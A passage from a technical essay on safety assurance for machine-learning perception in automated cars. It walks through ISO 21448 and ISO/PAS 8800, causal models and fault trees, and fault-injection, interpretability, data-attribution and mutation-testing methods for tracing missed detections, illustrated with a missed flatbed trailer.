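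The standard distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with others. The detector's weakness is a single-point functional insufficiency if the camera is the car's only sensor. It becomes a multiple-point one if the car has a radar that can also find the trailer, because the car then drives on only if the radar also has an insufficiency. Minimal cut sets with one member differ from those with several in the same way.

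People can be part of the triggering condition too. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a town commits direct misuse, and the car may then miss a stop sign. ISO classes falling asleep at the wheel as indirect misuse. The sleeping driver cannot cause the detector to miss anything, but cannot correct the car when it does. An analyst therefore has to place direct misuse before the output error in the chain and indirect misuse after the hazardous behaviour.

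ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because insufficiencies need different countermeasures from those in ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended function is safe. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which builds an error and failure model on ISO 21448, places functional insufficiencies of components under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. It finds, however, that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components well enough. Whether a team records a fault in the trailer case can therefore depend on which standard it applies.

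### A separate chain for AI systems

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, addresses broken parts and insufficiencies together. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. Clause 6.7, on error concepts, fault models and causal models, contains a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. An assurance model needs all three. The chain determines which entries to link, the classes help analysts search for causes, and the classification separates errors that affect safety from the many that don't.

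In ISO's draft of August 2024, engineers use the causal model to understand where functional insufficiencies come from and to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. The draft leaves hazard analysis to the standards for the whole vehicle, so a team has to connect the AI system's causal chain to a hazard identified elsewhere. The draft also covers systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance and does not depend on sensing its surroundings.

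The draft contains no detailed requirements that would guarantee acceptable risk, because AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument. Working through the root-cause classes can support that argument but not replace it.

### From a limit in the data to an unsafe action

Burton had urged in 2022 that ISO/PAS 8800, then still in preparation, should refer to a causal model of safety. The model he proposed adapts the chain from the 2004 taxonomy to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before it goes into use. It has five steps:

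1. **Cause.** The training data or the architecture has a limit. Suppose that only 12 of the 100,000 vehicles in the detector's training images are flatbed trailers.
2. **Insufficiency.** The trained model has a weakness as a result. It generalises poorly to low, flat vehicles.
3. **Erroneous output.** A triggering condition exposes the weakness. The trailer appears ahead, and the model omits it.
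4. **Inadequate post-processing.** The software after the model fails to catch or compensate for the error. A plausibility check that only examines reported objects, for instance, has nothing to examine.
5. **Unsafe action.** The ML system, which consists of the model and its post-processing, passes on a result that can lead the car to do something dangerous.

Burton gives three examples of causes. The first is a lack of scalable oversight, meaning that people cannot supervise enough of the model's behaviour to convey everything they want from it. The second is insufficient knowledge of the inputs the model will receive. The third is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use.

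The fourth step makes the chain useful to a designer because an output error of the model becomes a safety-related failure of the ML system only if the post-processing does not compensate for it. A team can therefore break the chain in two places without retraining anything else in the car. It can change the data or the architecture to remove or reduce the insufficiency, or it can add post-processing that catches the resulting errors, such as a second calculation with different inputs or a check that rejects results for unfamiliar images.

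Burton excludes wrong outputs caused by a broken processor or a bug in the program that runs the model, and assigns them to existing functional-safety standards. A failed memory chip can also make the detector omit the trailer, so his chain is only one branch of a complete assurance model.

### Two rows of the pedestrian table

Burton applies the model to a function that detects pedestrians. The function must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. A project has to set values for the range, N and the accuracy. Burton then works forwards from the kinds of insufficiency to their effects, as in an FMEA. The table below shows two of his rows, transposed.

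| | Wrong class | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | lack of generalisation | lack of robustness |
| Cause | underspecification, lack of scalable oversight | response of deep networks to minor changes in the input |
| Measure during design | balanced training set | adversarial training |
| Metric for that measure | coverage of a model of the operational design domain | robustness to attacks and other disturbances |
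| Measure in operation | none | robustness certificates |
| Metric for that measure | none | certifiable strength of the disturbance |

The first case is a wrong class, where the detector might find a person in a wheelchair but report a bicycle. On this account, the training examples did not make clear enough which people count as pedestrians, and the trained model fails to extend the category to the wheelchair user. The developers respond by balancing the training set. They check the result by listing the relevant features of the operational design domain and counting how many combinations the data contain. Four kinds of clothing, five postures and three kinds of light make 60 combinations, so images of 54 would give 90 per cent coverage.

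That metric measures the data and does not directly measure the detector's behaviour. It also depends on the list, so if nobody entered wheelchairs, coverage could reach 100 per cent with no wheelchairs in the data. This is made worse because the table has no operation-time measure that would catch the mistake on the road.

The detector misses the pedestrian for a different reason. It finds a person in one image but loses them when sensor noise or a slight change in the light alters the picture. The developers use adversarial training, which exposes the network to images altered to mislead it, and then measure how much disturbance it withstands. In operation, the system can also compute a robustness certificate, a guarantee that no disturbance up to a certain size would change the output for the current image.

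A certificate establishes that the output is stable, not that it is correct. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the undisturbed image, the certificate may only confirm that it would also miss them in slightly different ones. Burton warns that there may be no effective measure during operation against some classes of error, such as missed objects. False alarms are often easier to filter out afterwards, so he suggests that developers can accept more of them from the model in exchange for fewer missed pedestrians.

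In another row of his table, Burton attributes missed pedestrians to lack of generalisation, and the measures are a balanced training set and a comparison with data from another sensor. So the same kind of output error can call for different repairs, depending on which insufficiency the team believes caused it. Burton proposes to establish these links through engineering judgement and by investigating statistical correlations between properties of the inputs, the model and the evidence. The listed causes are hypotheses until somebody has done that work.

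### Broken parts and insufficiencies in one tree

The car keeps driving whether the detector's processor breaks or the detector simply fails to recognise the trailer. An analyst looking for every way this can happen needs both causes in one model. Zeller's component fault and deficiency trees extend component fault trees for this purpose. They add deficiencies, each of which combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition, and measures that mitigate a deficiency or a failure.

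The extension needs little new mathematics. Component fault trees are Boolean models, as *ArChes* (2021) notes, and a deficiency is just one more event that either occurs or does not. A US patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), includes a small example with one component. Adapted to the detector, it reads:

detector omits the trailer = (processor fails OR deficiency occurs) AND runtime check misses the problem

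The tree has two minimal cut sets. One contains the processor's failure and the missed check, and the other contains the deficiency and the missed check. Neither the failure nor the deficiency is enough on its own. But this holds only if the check is separate from what it monitors. If it runs on the same processor, one hardware failure disables both, and the first cut set shrinks to that failure alone. If the check is a second network trained on the same images, it may have the same trouble with flatbed trailers. The patent calls such a shared weakness a common cause deficiency, by analogy with common cause failures.

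Zeller tried the method on a small rover that brakes by itself. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a neural network that analyses camera images, and combines the two. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. The analysts created a tree element for each component, working from the actuators back to the sensors, and used the cut sets to find places where a safety measure was missing. Zeller concludes that the method is feasible. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes a plan to use such trees for a driverless train and feed the results into an assurance case.

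One of the open points on Zeller's list is whether analysts should always merge the insufficiency with its triggering condition. Suppose the car has two cameras with separate detectors, and low sun blinds both. With merged events, the tree for losing sight of the trailer is:

deficiency A AND deficiency B

This looks as if two separate things have to go wrong. If the analyst separates the events, the tree becomes:

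(insufficiency A AND low sun) AND (insufficiency B AND low sun) = insufficiency A AND insufficiency B AND low sun

Both insufficiencies are always present, so in practice low sun is enough to blind the car. The merged tree does not show this unless somebody adds the shared condition by hand. Separate events make the tree larger, but they seem safer wherever one condition can affect several components.

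The sources also differ on whether deficiencies can be quantified. According to the patent, analysts can attach probabilities to deficiencies as they do to failures, but Zeller reported in 2023 that no approach for quantifying them was available yet. The tree can therefore include these probabilities, but an analyst would have had no accepted way to obtain them.

### Looking for causes along the training pipeline

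A deficiency is a basic event in a fault tree, so the analysis stops there. Finding out how the deficiency got into the detector requires looking at how the developers made it. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, proposes a method for this. They come from Torc Robotics, which develops automated vehicles, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

The ML FMEA adapts the process FMEA, which manufacturers use to examine the steps of production instead of the parts of a product. It treats training as a production process with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. For each step, a template lists ways it can go wrong and practices that could prevent this. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of further cases.

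For the trailer, a team might find these candidates:

- **Requesting data:** nobody asked for images of flatbed trailers.
- **Collecting data:** somebody asked, but the recording vehicles met very few.
- **Preprocessing:** a script discarded objects below a certain height as probable labelling mistakes.
- **Analysing the model:** the developers relied on one overall figure. With 12 trailers among 100,000 vehicles, missing every trailer lowers the share of vehicles found by only 0.012 percentage points.
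- **Validating the model:** the test images contained no flatbed trailers either.

The first three can create the weakness. The other two can't, but they explain why nobody noticed it before release.

The team ranks its findings by a risk priority number, the product of ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means that the problem is hard to spot. A shortage of trailer images might score 10 × 4 × 7 = 280. If the developers add an automatic count of images for each type of vehicle, the detection rating might fall to 2 and the product to 80. These numbers help the team decide what to fix first. They are not probabilities, and the count alone adds no images, so the drop from 280 to 80 does not mean that the car will miss fewer trailers by any particular factor.

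The template's rows vary in usefulness. Schmitt and colleagues recommend varied data collection that includes rare events, which directly addresses the shortage of trailers. But for inadequate feature engineering, meaning a poor choice of properties computed from the raw data, they recommend documenting all transformations. Documentation makes the problem easier to trace but doesn't supply the missing property. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work, so the paper contains no evidence yet that teams using the template produce safer models.

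The method nevertheless recovers part of what was lost with line-by-line code review. A reviewer can't find the reason for an omission by reading the weights, but can read the data request, the preprocessing script and the list of test images. This review yields a set of possible causes. All five candidates could be true at once, and the template cannot determine which of them affected the detector's output.

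### Does "insufficiency" name a cause?

Explaining the omission by a functional insufficiency may be circular. ISO notes that functional insufficiencies lead "by definition" to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with misuse. If a weakness counts as an insufficiency only because something went wrong, then saying that the car drove on because of an insufficiency adds nothing. In the standard's own example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and one of the suggested performance insufficiencies is "misclassification by algorithm". But the misclassification is the wrong output, so it cannot also be the reason for that output.

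The circle also arises in components that were not trained, because any fault is defined by its effect, as the judged or supposed cause of an error. This is harmless for the tracker because an engineer can identify the rule that deletes stationary objects without referring to any accident. The rule is in the code even if the car has never met a broken-down vehicle. The engineer can also predict which other objects the tracker will delete, and remove the rule to see whether they reappear.

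A proposed insufficiency can be tested in the same way. Someone must be able to check it without pointing to the output error it is supposed to explain, and it should predict something besides that error. Some of the candidates for the trailer meet these requirements better than others.

| Proposed cause | How to check it independently | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Colours arrive in the wrong order | read the code | more errors on many kinds of vehicle |
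| 12 trailers among 100,000 vehicles | count the training data | fewer misses after adding trailers |
| Poor generalisation to low, flat vehicles | test on other such vehicles | misses of car transporters and low-loaders |
| The detector failed to detect the trailer | no independent check | nothing |

The last entry is empty, but the third, "poor generalisation", summarises how the detector behaves on a whole class of inputs, so it goes beyond the one omission and could turn out to be false. It is rather like explaining a broken cup by calling it brittle. That identifies a lasting property of the cup and gives a reason not to drop the next one, but it doesn't explain what makes the material brittle. Some insufficiencies in ISO 21448 explain more. For example, an engineer can measure a sensor's limited range on a test track and use it to predict which objects the car will miss.

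Counting the trailers shows that there were few of them, but not that the shortage caused the omission. To test that, the developers would have to add images of trailers, retrain the detector and compare the results. They would also need to retrain a second detector with the same number of extra images of ordinary cars, because any retraining changes the weights and may change the outputs. If only the detector with the extra trailers improves, and does so in repeated runs, there is good reason to think the shortage was a cause.

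Few teams will do this for every output error, and the best defence of "insufficiency" is that they often don't need to, because the term still helps them choose design measures. Burton's table lists adversarial training for pedestrians missed because of a lack of robustness, and a balanced training set for those missed because of a lack of generalisation. A team that records only "missed pedestrian" has no basis for choosing between them. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* similarly defends its classification of insufficiencies as a help in choosing mitigations that work for a wider range of triggering conditions.

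This defence works only if the team treats the choice as provisional. If the team diagnoses a lack of robustness and trains the detector on disturbed images of cars, but the detector still misses flatbed trailers, the diagnosis was probably wrong. A successful fix is only sometimes evidence about the cause. If the detector misses fewer trailers after the team adds them to the training data, that supports a diagnosis of inadequate data. Adding a radar that finds the trailer may protect the car just as well, but its success is no evidence about the cause because it would work whatever was wrong with the detector.

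ISO lets analysts write "potential functional insufficiency" until they have established that a weakness can contribute to hazardous behaviour. An assurance model could similarly mark the causes of a weakness as potential, one link earlier in the chain. The entry "detector recognises flatbed trailers poorly" can count as established once tests confirm it, but "too few trailers in the training data" remains a potential cause until somebody has retrained the detector and checked.

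## Can a wrong output be traced to a cause inside the network?

Reviewing how the developers made the detector leaves several possible reasons why it missed the trailer. With ordinary software, an engineer would next run the program on the recorded images to find the step where the computation goes wrong. This works well for the tracker. The engineer stops it after each step and compares its list of objects with the correct list. The broken-down vehicle is on the list before the rule about stationary objects runs and missing afterwards, so the engineer can see the fault produce an error.

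The detector's intermediate values, called activations, are just as easy to record, but they have no specified correct value because training compares only the final output with a label. Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.3 for the trailer, and a weight of 2 turns this into a contribution of 0.6 to the next layer. If the developers doubled all the weights leading into that unit and halved all those leading out, the activation would be 0.6 and the next layer would still receive 0.6. This holds for the common type of unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Two detectors can therefore give the same output for every image with different activations at this point, neither of which is wrong.

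Even an odd-looking activation could seldom be traced to one weight, because the response to a trailer depends on many weights together, and each of them also affects the response to cars, bridges and lamp posts. A single weight can still have a large effect. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), a network correctly found a dog in a picture, but after researchers changed one carefully chosen bit, it missed the dog and reported a bird on the dog's tail. So the detector contains errors in the sense of the 2004 taxonomy, but the first one anybody can identify is usually the output error.

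### Flipped bits

A flipped bit in a stored weight makes a useful contrast. Radiation or a low supply voltage can turn a 0 in memory into a 1. This is a classical fault, because anyone with a copy of the released weights can say which value is wrong. Engineers can also inject it deliberately, run the network on the same input with and without it, and subtract the activations. *TrainSDC* (2026), which examines corrupted calculations during the training of small language models, expresses the difference as:

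R = ‖x_fault − x_clean‖ / ‖x_clean‖

Here x is the list of activations at some point in the network, and the bars denote its overall size. If R is 0.02, the fault has shifted the activations by 2 per cent of that size. If R is above 1, the shift is larger than the original activations.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks to measure how errors propagate. They first made the models deterministic, so that any difference came from the fault. Errors tended to shrink in layers that output more numbers than they take in, and to grow in layers that output fewer. Early parts of the networks could partly correct themselves.

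The damage depends on which bit flips and on the number it belongs to. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and 2 into 0. Flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by only 0.00000006. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups a layer's values into ranges that react similarly to a flip, and concentrates fault injections on ranges that are common and hard to predict. On average, this required 44.9 times fewer injections for activations and 11.2 times fewer for weights.

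Such savings matter because nobody can try every combination of weight, bit and image. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) injected about 21,700 weight faults per image class in one classifier, which gives a margin of error of 0.87 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. Halving that margin would take four times as many injections.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, traced the effects of flipped bits through to collisions. They ran openpilot, an open-source driving-assistance system, in a simulator and flipped bits in the network that predicts the car's path. Each test flipped two bits, because standard error-correcting memory can repair one flip but not two. To find harmful pairs, they tried flips in the 100 weights with the greatest estimated influence on the path and kept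 whichever bent it most in a dangerous direction. They ran 400 simulated drives of up to a minute each, 20 for every combination of four traffic scenes and five kinds of dangerous behaviour. The table shows the percentage of drives with each outcome.

| Flipped bits | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two random bits, random moment | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
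| Two chosen bits, random moment | 31 | 68 | 21.5 | 59 |
| Two chosen bits, dangerous moment | 42.25 | 76 | 24.5 | 61 |

A moment could be dangerous because the car was already close behind another vehicle and gaining on it. Two random bit flips had almost no detectable effect, but two chosen ones led to a side collision in 61 per cent of drives. That figure is closer to a worst case, most relevant to an attacker who can choose the bits, and is not the probability that a cosmic ray causes a crash. Zhao and colleagues also note that other scenes might reveal other dangerous moments.

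Random bit flips can also hit a critical weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 100 trials of random flips in a small language model. Most barely changed its predictions, but five ruined them. In representative bad trials, the researchers traced the damage to weights connected to a single activation channel. That channel reached a value of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The error in a layer's output is the activation multiplied by the change in the weight, so the same flip caused an error about 30 times as large there as it would at a neighbour with an activation of 0.2.

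*BitFlipScope* (2025) describes how to find the flipped bit. If engineers have a clean copy of the model, they can compare the two and narrow the search to a block, then a layer, then a weight. Without a clean copy, they can look for the faulty block by scaling the contributions of different blocks and observing how much the output changes. There is no clean copy in the case of the missed trailer, because the fault may be in the released weights themselves.

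### Regions where failures gather

An engineer can also identify the images on which a network fails without examining its internals. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow the term "defect domain" from software testing for the set of inputs that lead to incorrect behaviour. They use measures of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather and light a test set covers, to decide which images to add. A drop in performance then shows that the new images have exposed a weakness, as happened in both of their case studies, a stop-sign recogniser and a network that marks railway tracks. But as Sahu and Carlan say, there is still no indication of how such quality measures help to detect or reduce defects.

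In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) group inputs without a prepared list of conditions. Their program condenses each input into a short list of numbers and clusters similar inputs. It does this in several ways and keeps the grouping whose clusters a separate network can best tell apart. They tested the method on networks with deliberately seeded faults. Inputs from well-chosen clusters, 9 per cent of the total, exposed the faults with a probability of 100 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the same number of random inputs.

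For the motorway car, such a map might contain a cluster of low, flat vehicles with many misses, which would help the team describe the triggering condition. But somebody has to look at the images in a cluster and decide what they have in common. The map also leaves out any kind of vehicle that nobody photographed.

It is also easy to read too much into a cluster. Suppose another one contains images taken in fog, and the detector misses 60 of 1,000 vehicles there but only 20 of 1,000 in clear weather. Fog seems to triple the miss rate. The foggy images, however, come from a route with many flatbed trailers:

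| Missed vehicles | Fog | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Flatbed trailers | 55 of 500 | 11 of 100 |
| Other vehicles | 5 of 500 | 9 of 900 |
| All vehicles | 60 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |

The detector misses 11 per cent of trailers and 1 per cent of other vehicles in both kinds of weather, so fog makes no difference in this example. We can see this in the table only because somebody recorded each vehicle's type.

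A more direct test is to add fog to clear images and leave everything else unchanged. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a set of 350,751 robot-camera images with added fog, rain, low light or camera faults. If the detector finds a vehicle in the original image and misses it in the foggy copy, the added fog caused the miss. Whether real fog would have the same effect depends on how realistic the artificial fog is. The test also does not show why the detector is weak in fog.

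### Changing activations

Engineers can also intervene inside the network. The basic experiment, activation patching, needs two runs. For instance, one run might use a scene with a van, which the detector finds, and the other the same scene with the trailer, which it misses. The engineer copies some activations from the van run into the trailer run, lets the computation continue, and checks whether the detector now reports a vehicle. If it does, the copied activations probably carry information that the trailer run lacked.

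The copying can also go the other way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, defines the importance of a part S of the network for an input x as:

s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with the activations in S replaced))

M is a score computed from the network's output f. If the detector's "vehicle" score for the van drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the activations in S are replaced with those from the trailer run, then s is 0.6.

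This score can mislead when several parts do the same job. Suppose channels A and B can each sustain the detection of the van alone. Replacing either one has no effect because the other still works, so both score 0. Replacing both removes the detection. In fault-tree terms, A and B form a minimal cut set with two members, and testing one part at a time finds only those with one. Testing pairs would find A and B, but even 100 channels form 4,950 pairs.

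Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found this problem in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2, an early language model. The effect of some components depended on the state of others, so patching made those components look irrelevant or more important than they were. Vaidvanathan and Arbour prove that this distortion grows with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and that it is negligible where the network responds almost linearly between them. This is a good reason to use pairs of images that differ as little as possible.

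A patch can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a single successful patch as weak evidence. The case is strong if patching a part restores the behaviour, disabling it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the results hold for new examples. *Position* (2026), which audits causal claims about the insides of networks, lists assumptions behind such work, including that the tested parts account for every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. It cites a study that patched ten components of GPT-2 without stating that they covered all the pathways.

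Much of this evidence comes from language models on narrow tasks, so it is unclear how well it applies to a road detector. Even a convincing result would only show where the network loses information about the trailer. To learn why training produced such a network, the developers have to examine the training data.

### Attributing an output to training examples

Data attribution estimates how an output would have changed if a particular training example had been absent. This can be tested directly by removing the example and retraining, but doing so for each of the detector's 100,000 vehicles would take 100,000 training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that requires less computation, the influence function, which estimates how the weights, and therefore the output, would shift if one example counted very slightly more. *On the Fragility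 of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists three other families of methods, which measure what an example adds to various subsets of the data, follow its influence through the stages of training, or predict the result of retraining with a model that requires less computation.

In a test reported in *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted a known cause of error by putting false facts into a language model's training data, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". They measured how often the trained model repeated these false facts. They then ranked the training examples using either an attribution method or a simpler baseline, removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject, and retrained the model. The false answers became rarer with the attribution method's ranking than with the baseline's.

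Other results are less encouraging. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews benchmarks with conflicting conclusions. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the network at all, beats attribution methods based on the network's gradients on some benchmarks and loses on others. Where BM25 wins, similarity of wording is a better guide to the relevant documents than estimated influence.

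The method only partly fits the missed trailer. If labellers had marked several trailers as background, a good method might rank those images near the top. But if one of 12 correctly labelled trailers were removed, training on the other 11 would probably produce much the same detector, so each would appear to have little influence. The suspected cause here is missing images, and attribution can only rank images that are in the data.

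### Seeding faults on purpose

Mutation testing starts from a known cause and examines the outputs it produces. Engineers create a mutant by seeding a small fault in a network, either before training, for instance by deleting some of the data, or afterwards, by altering the weights. A test input "kills" the mutant if the original network gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong. Mutants are useful stand-ins for real faults only if they behave like them.

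Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, checked this against 86 real faults with known corrections, 67 in training programs and 19 in data. Because training is partly random, they trained the faulty and corrected versions five times each. They also trained each mutant seeded before training five times, and made the other mutants from the five corrected networks. They recorded the share of networks that each test input killed. A small example with invented numbers shows how they compared a mutant with a real fault.

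| Test image | Killed, mutant | Killed, real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Coupling strength is the sum of the smaller values divided by the mutant's sum, here 1.0 / 1.4 = 0.71. It measures how far the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones, here 1.0 / 2.4 = 0.42. It is lower because the third image exposes the real fault but never kills the mutant.

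Mutants seeded before training resembled the real faults more closely than those seeded after training. They had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, although Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favour of these mutants. The resemblance was still modest, since even the best kinds of seeded fault had a median coupling of only about 0.6, and median overlaps ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. Data faults were harder to imitate than program faults, so a shortage of trailers in the training data may be hard to imitate. The more realistic mutants also take longer to produce because each one needs its own training. Earlier studies that Ahmed and colleagues cite found that mutants seeded after training take 61 to 150 times less time.

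These findings also affect the evaluation of *TOPOMAP*, whose seeded faults came from DeepCrime, the tool Ahmed and colleagues used to seed faults before training. Clusters that expose seeded faults efficiently may be less efficient at exposing real ones. The 86 real faults are a selected group, since each came with a fix and could be reproduced. All were in classifiers, so the study does not cover objects that a detector misses.

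Mutants can also help locate a fault. Engineers seed faults at different points, one at a time, and look for the mutant that fails on the same images as the network under investigation. This works only if the mutant fails for the same reason as the real network. Ahmed and colleagues leave open whether their most realistic mutants share the mechanism of the real fault. Deleting trailers from the training data and damaging an early layer might both produce a detector that misses trailers. A match therefore gives the team a possible cause to investigate, and confirming it may well require retraining.

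### Did too few fog images cause the miss?

Suppose the detector has also missed a van in fog, and tests with artificial fog confirm that fog makes it miss vehicles. The developers suspect that they trained it on too few foggy images. They can show that misses are common in fog by counting them. To test whether the shortage of foggy images caused this miss, they need to train another detector on more foggy images and check whether it detects the van.

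As with the trailer, the experiment needs a comparison group trained on the same number of other images. The developers could train ten detectors on the original data, ten on that data plus 5,000 foggy images, and ten on that data plus 5,000 clear ones. They would then show all 30 the image of the van. The results might look like this.

| Training data | Detectors that miss the van |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 of 10 |
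| With 5,000 more clear images | 8 of 10 |
| With 5,000 more foggy images | 2 of 10 |

Adding foggy images helps, while adding images in general hardly does, which is good evidence that the shortage of foggy images contributed to the miss. The shortage was not the whole cause, because one detector trained on the original data found the van and two trained with the extra foggy images still missed it.

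Results from only a few training runs can be misleading. Suppose developers train three detectors with extra foggy images and three with extra clear ones, and every detector in the foggy group misses fewer vehicles than any in the clear group. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so chance alone would produce this pattern 1 time in 20. With five detectors in each group, it would do so 1 time in 252.

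Testing a single suspected cause this way takes a lot of computation and labour. If one training run occupies eight processors for two days, 30 runs take 480 processor-days, and the team also has to collect and label 10,000 images. Training the existing detector a little further on foggy images would take less work, but it would only show whether such images can repair the detector.

Even the full experiment can give distorted results. The new foggy images may come from other roads, show more vans or have more careful labels, so the clear images have to match them in these respects. If the extra images lengthen training, the detectors trained on the original data need as many training steps as the others. Fog may also hide a van so thoroughly that the camera records nothing useful, and then no amount of training data would help.

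Adding foggy images might also compensate for a different weakness. Suppose a preprocessing step reduces the contrast of every image, which does little harm in clear weather but makes vehicles in fog almost invisible to the detector. With enough foggy examples, the network might learn to detect these vehicles despite the low contrast. To check for this, the developers can correct the preprocessing, keep the original training images and train another ten detectors. If most of these also detect the van, the miss depended on both the low contrast and the shortage of foggy images, and correcting the preprocessing is probably the cheaper repair.

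## When does a wrong output become a hazard?

Even if the developers find out why the detector missed the van, they still have to decide whether misses of this kind can hurt anyone. They can't tell this from the detector's accuracy. Suppose two detectors each miss a vehicle in 60 of 3,000 test images, an error rate of 2 per cent. The first misses single images scattered over many drives, and the car stops every time. The second misses the same flatbed trailer in 60 images in a row, ten more than the motorway car can miss and still stop in time, so the car hits the trailer.

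To tell whether a wrong output will become a hazard, an engineer has to know what the rest of the car does with the output and how long it stays wrong.

### Errors that change a decision

Many detection errors have no effect on driving. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran a detector on the same road images at low and high resolution. They passed each list of detected objects to a simple controller that keeps its speed, decelerates or brakes hard. A loss score penalised the controller for braking too little, braking needlessly or changing its command. The higher resolution changed this score for only 273 of 3,376 images, and worsened it for 40 per cent of those. In one image, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software placed it in the path, so the controller braked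 hard.

In a larger set of 34,149 images, the higher resolution changed the score for 2,893 images and worsened 47 per cent of those scores. Using high resolution for every image reduced the total loss by 1.1 per cent, with an uncertainty range from an 18 per cent increase to a 17 per cent reduction. A detector can therefore find more objects without reliably improving braking.

An engineer can also work out in advance where a missed object would matter. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, add a hypothetical object to the list, run the controller again and note whether its command changes. For the motorway car, a hypothetical vehicle 60 metres ahead in the lane would trigger braking, while one on the hard shoulder would not. The objects whose omission matters form the set:

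Z(S) = {x : π(S ∪ {x}) ≠ π(S)}

Here S is the current list of objects, π is the controller's rule for choosing a command, and x is the hypothetical object with its position and speed. Pham Cong and colleagues examined at high resolution only the image regions where an object in Z(S) would appear and those containing the detections behind the current command. The resulting command matched the one from a full high-resolution image in about 98 per cent of cases, although the detector processed only about a quarter of the pixels. Matching commands can still both be wrong, for example if the detector misses a vehicle at both resolutions.

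A score for a single decision may also be a poor predictor of safety over the rest of the drive. Pham Cong and Ho examined 70 simulated cases in which the change of resolution affected safety over the next eight seconds. The effect went in the direction suggested by the single decision in 57 per cent of them (uncertainty range 41 to 73 per cent), which may be no better than chance.

### Scoring errors by their consequences

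Other researchers have tried to build the consequences of errors into the accuracy measure itself. *EPSM* (2025) notes that a perception system can have high precision and recall and still make errors that lead to severe accidents. (Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the system reports.) It proposes a combined safety score for objects and lanes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and for the damage a collision could cause. Its single score makes systems easy to compare but does not show how hard the car would have to brake.

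Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use physical units instead. For a missed object, they calculate the braking that the car would need to avoid it, and take the highest value reached during the miss. For a stationary vehicle, the formula is:

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the car's speed, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the car must brake at 2.7 metres per second every second (m/s²) to stop before reaching a broken-down vehicle 125 metres ahead. If the vehicle is 62.5 metres ahead, the car must brake at 5.7 m/s², which falls in their "critical" class. At 40 metres it must brake at 9.6 m/s², close to the physical limit of the brakes.

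Kaul and colleagues assess the false detection of an object by multiplying the average needless braking by how long the detection lasts, which gives the speed lost. One false detection lasted 19 seconds and never called for braking above 1.6 m/s², but the lost speed added up to 7.2 m/s.

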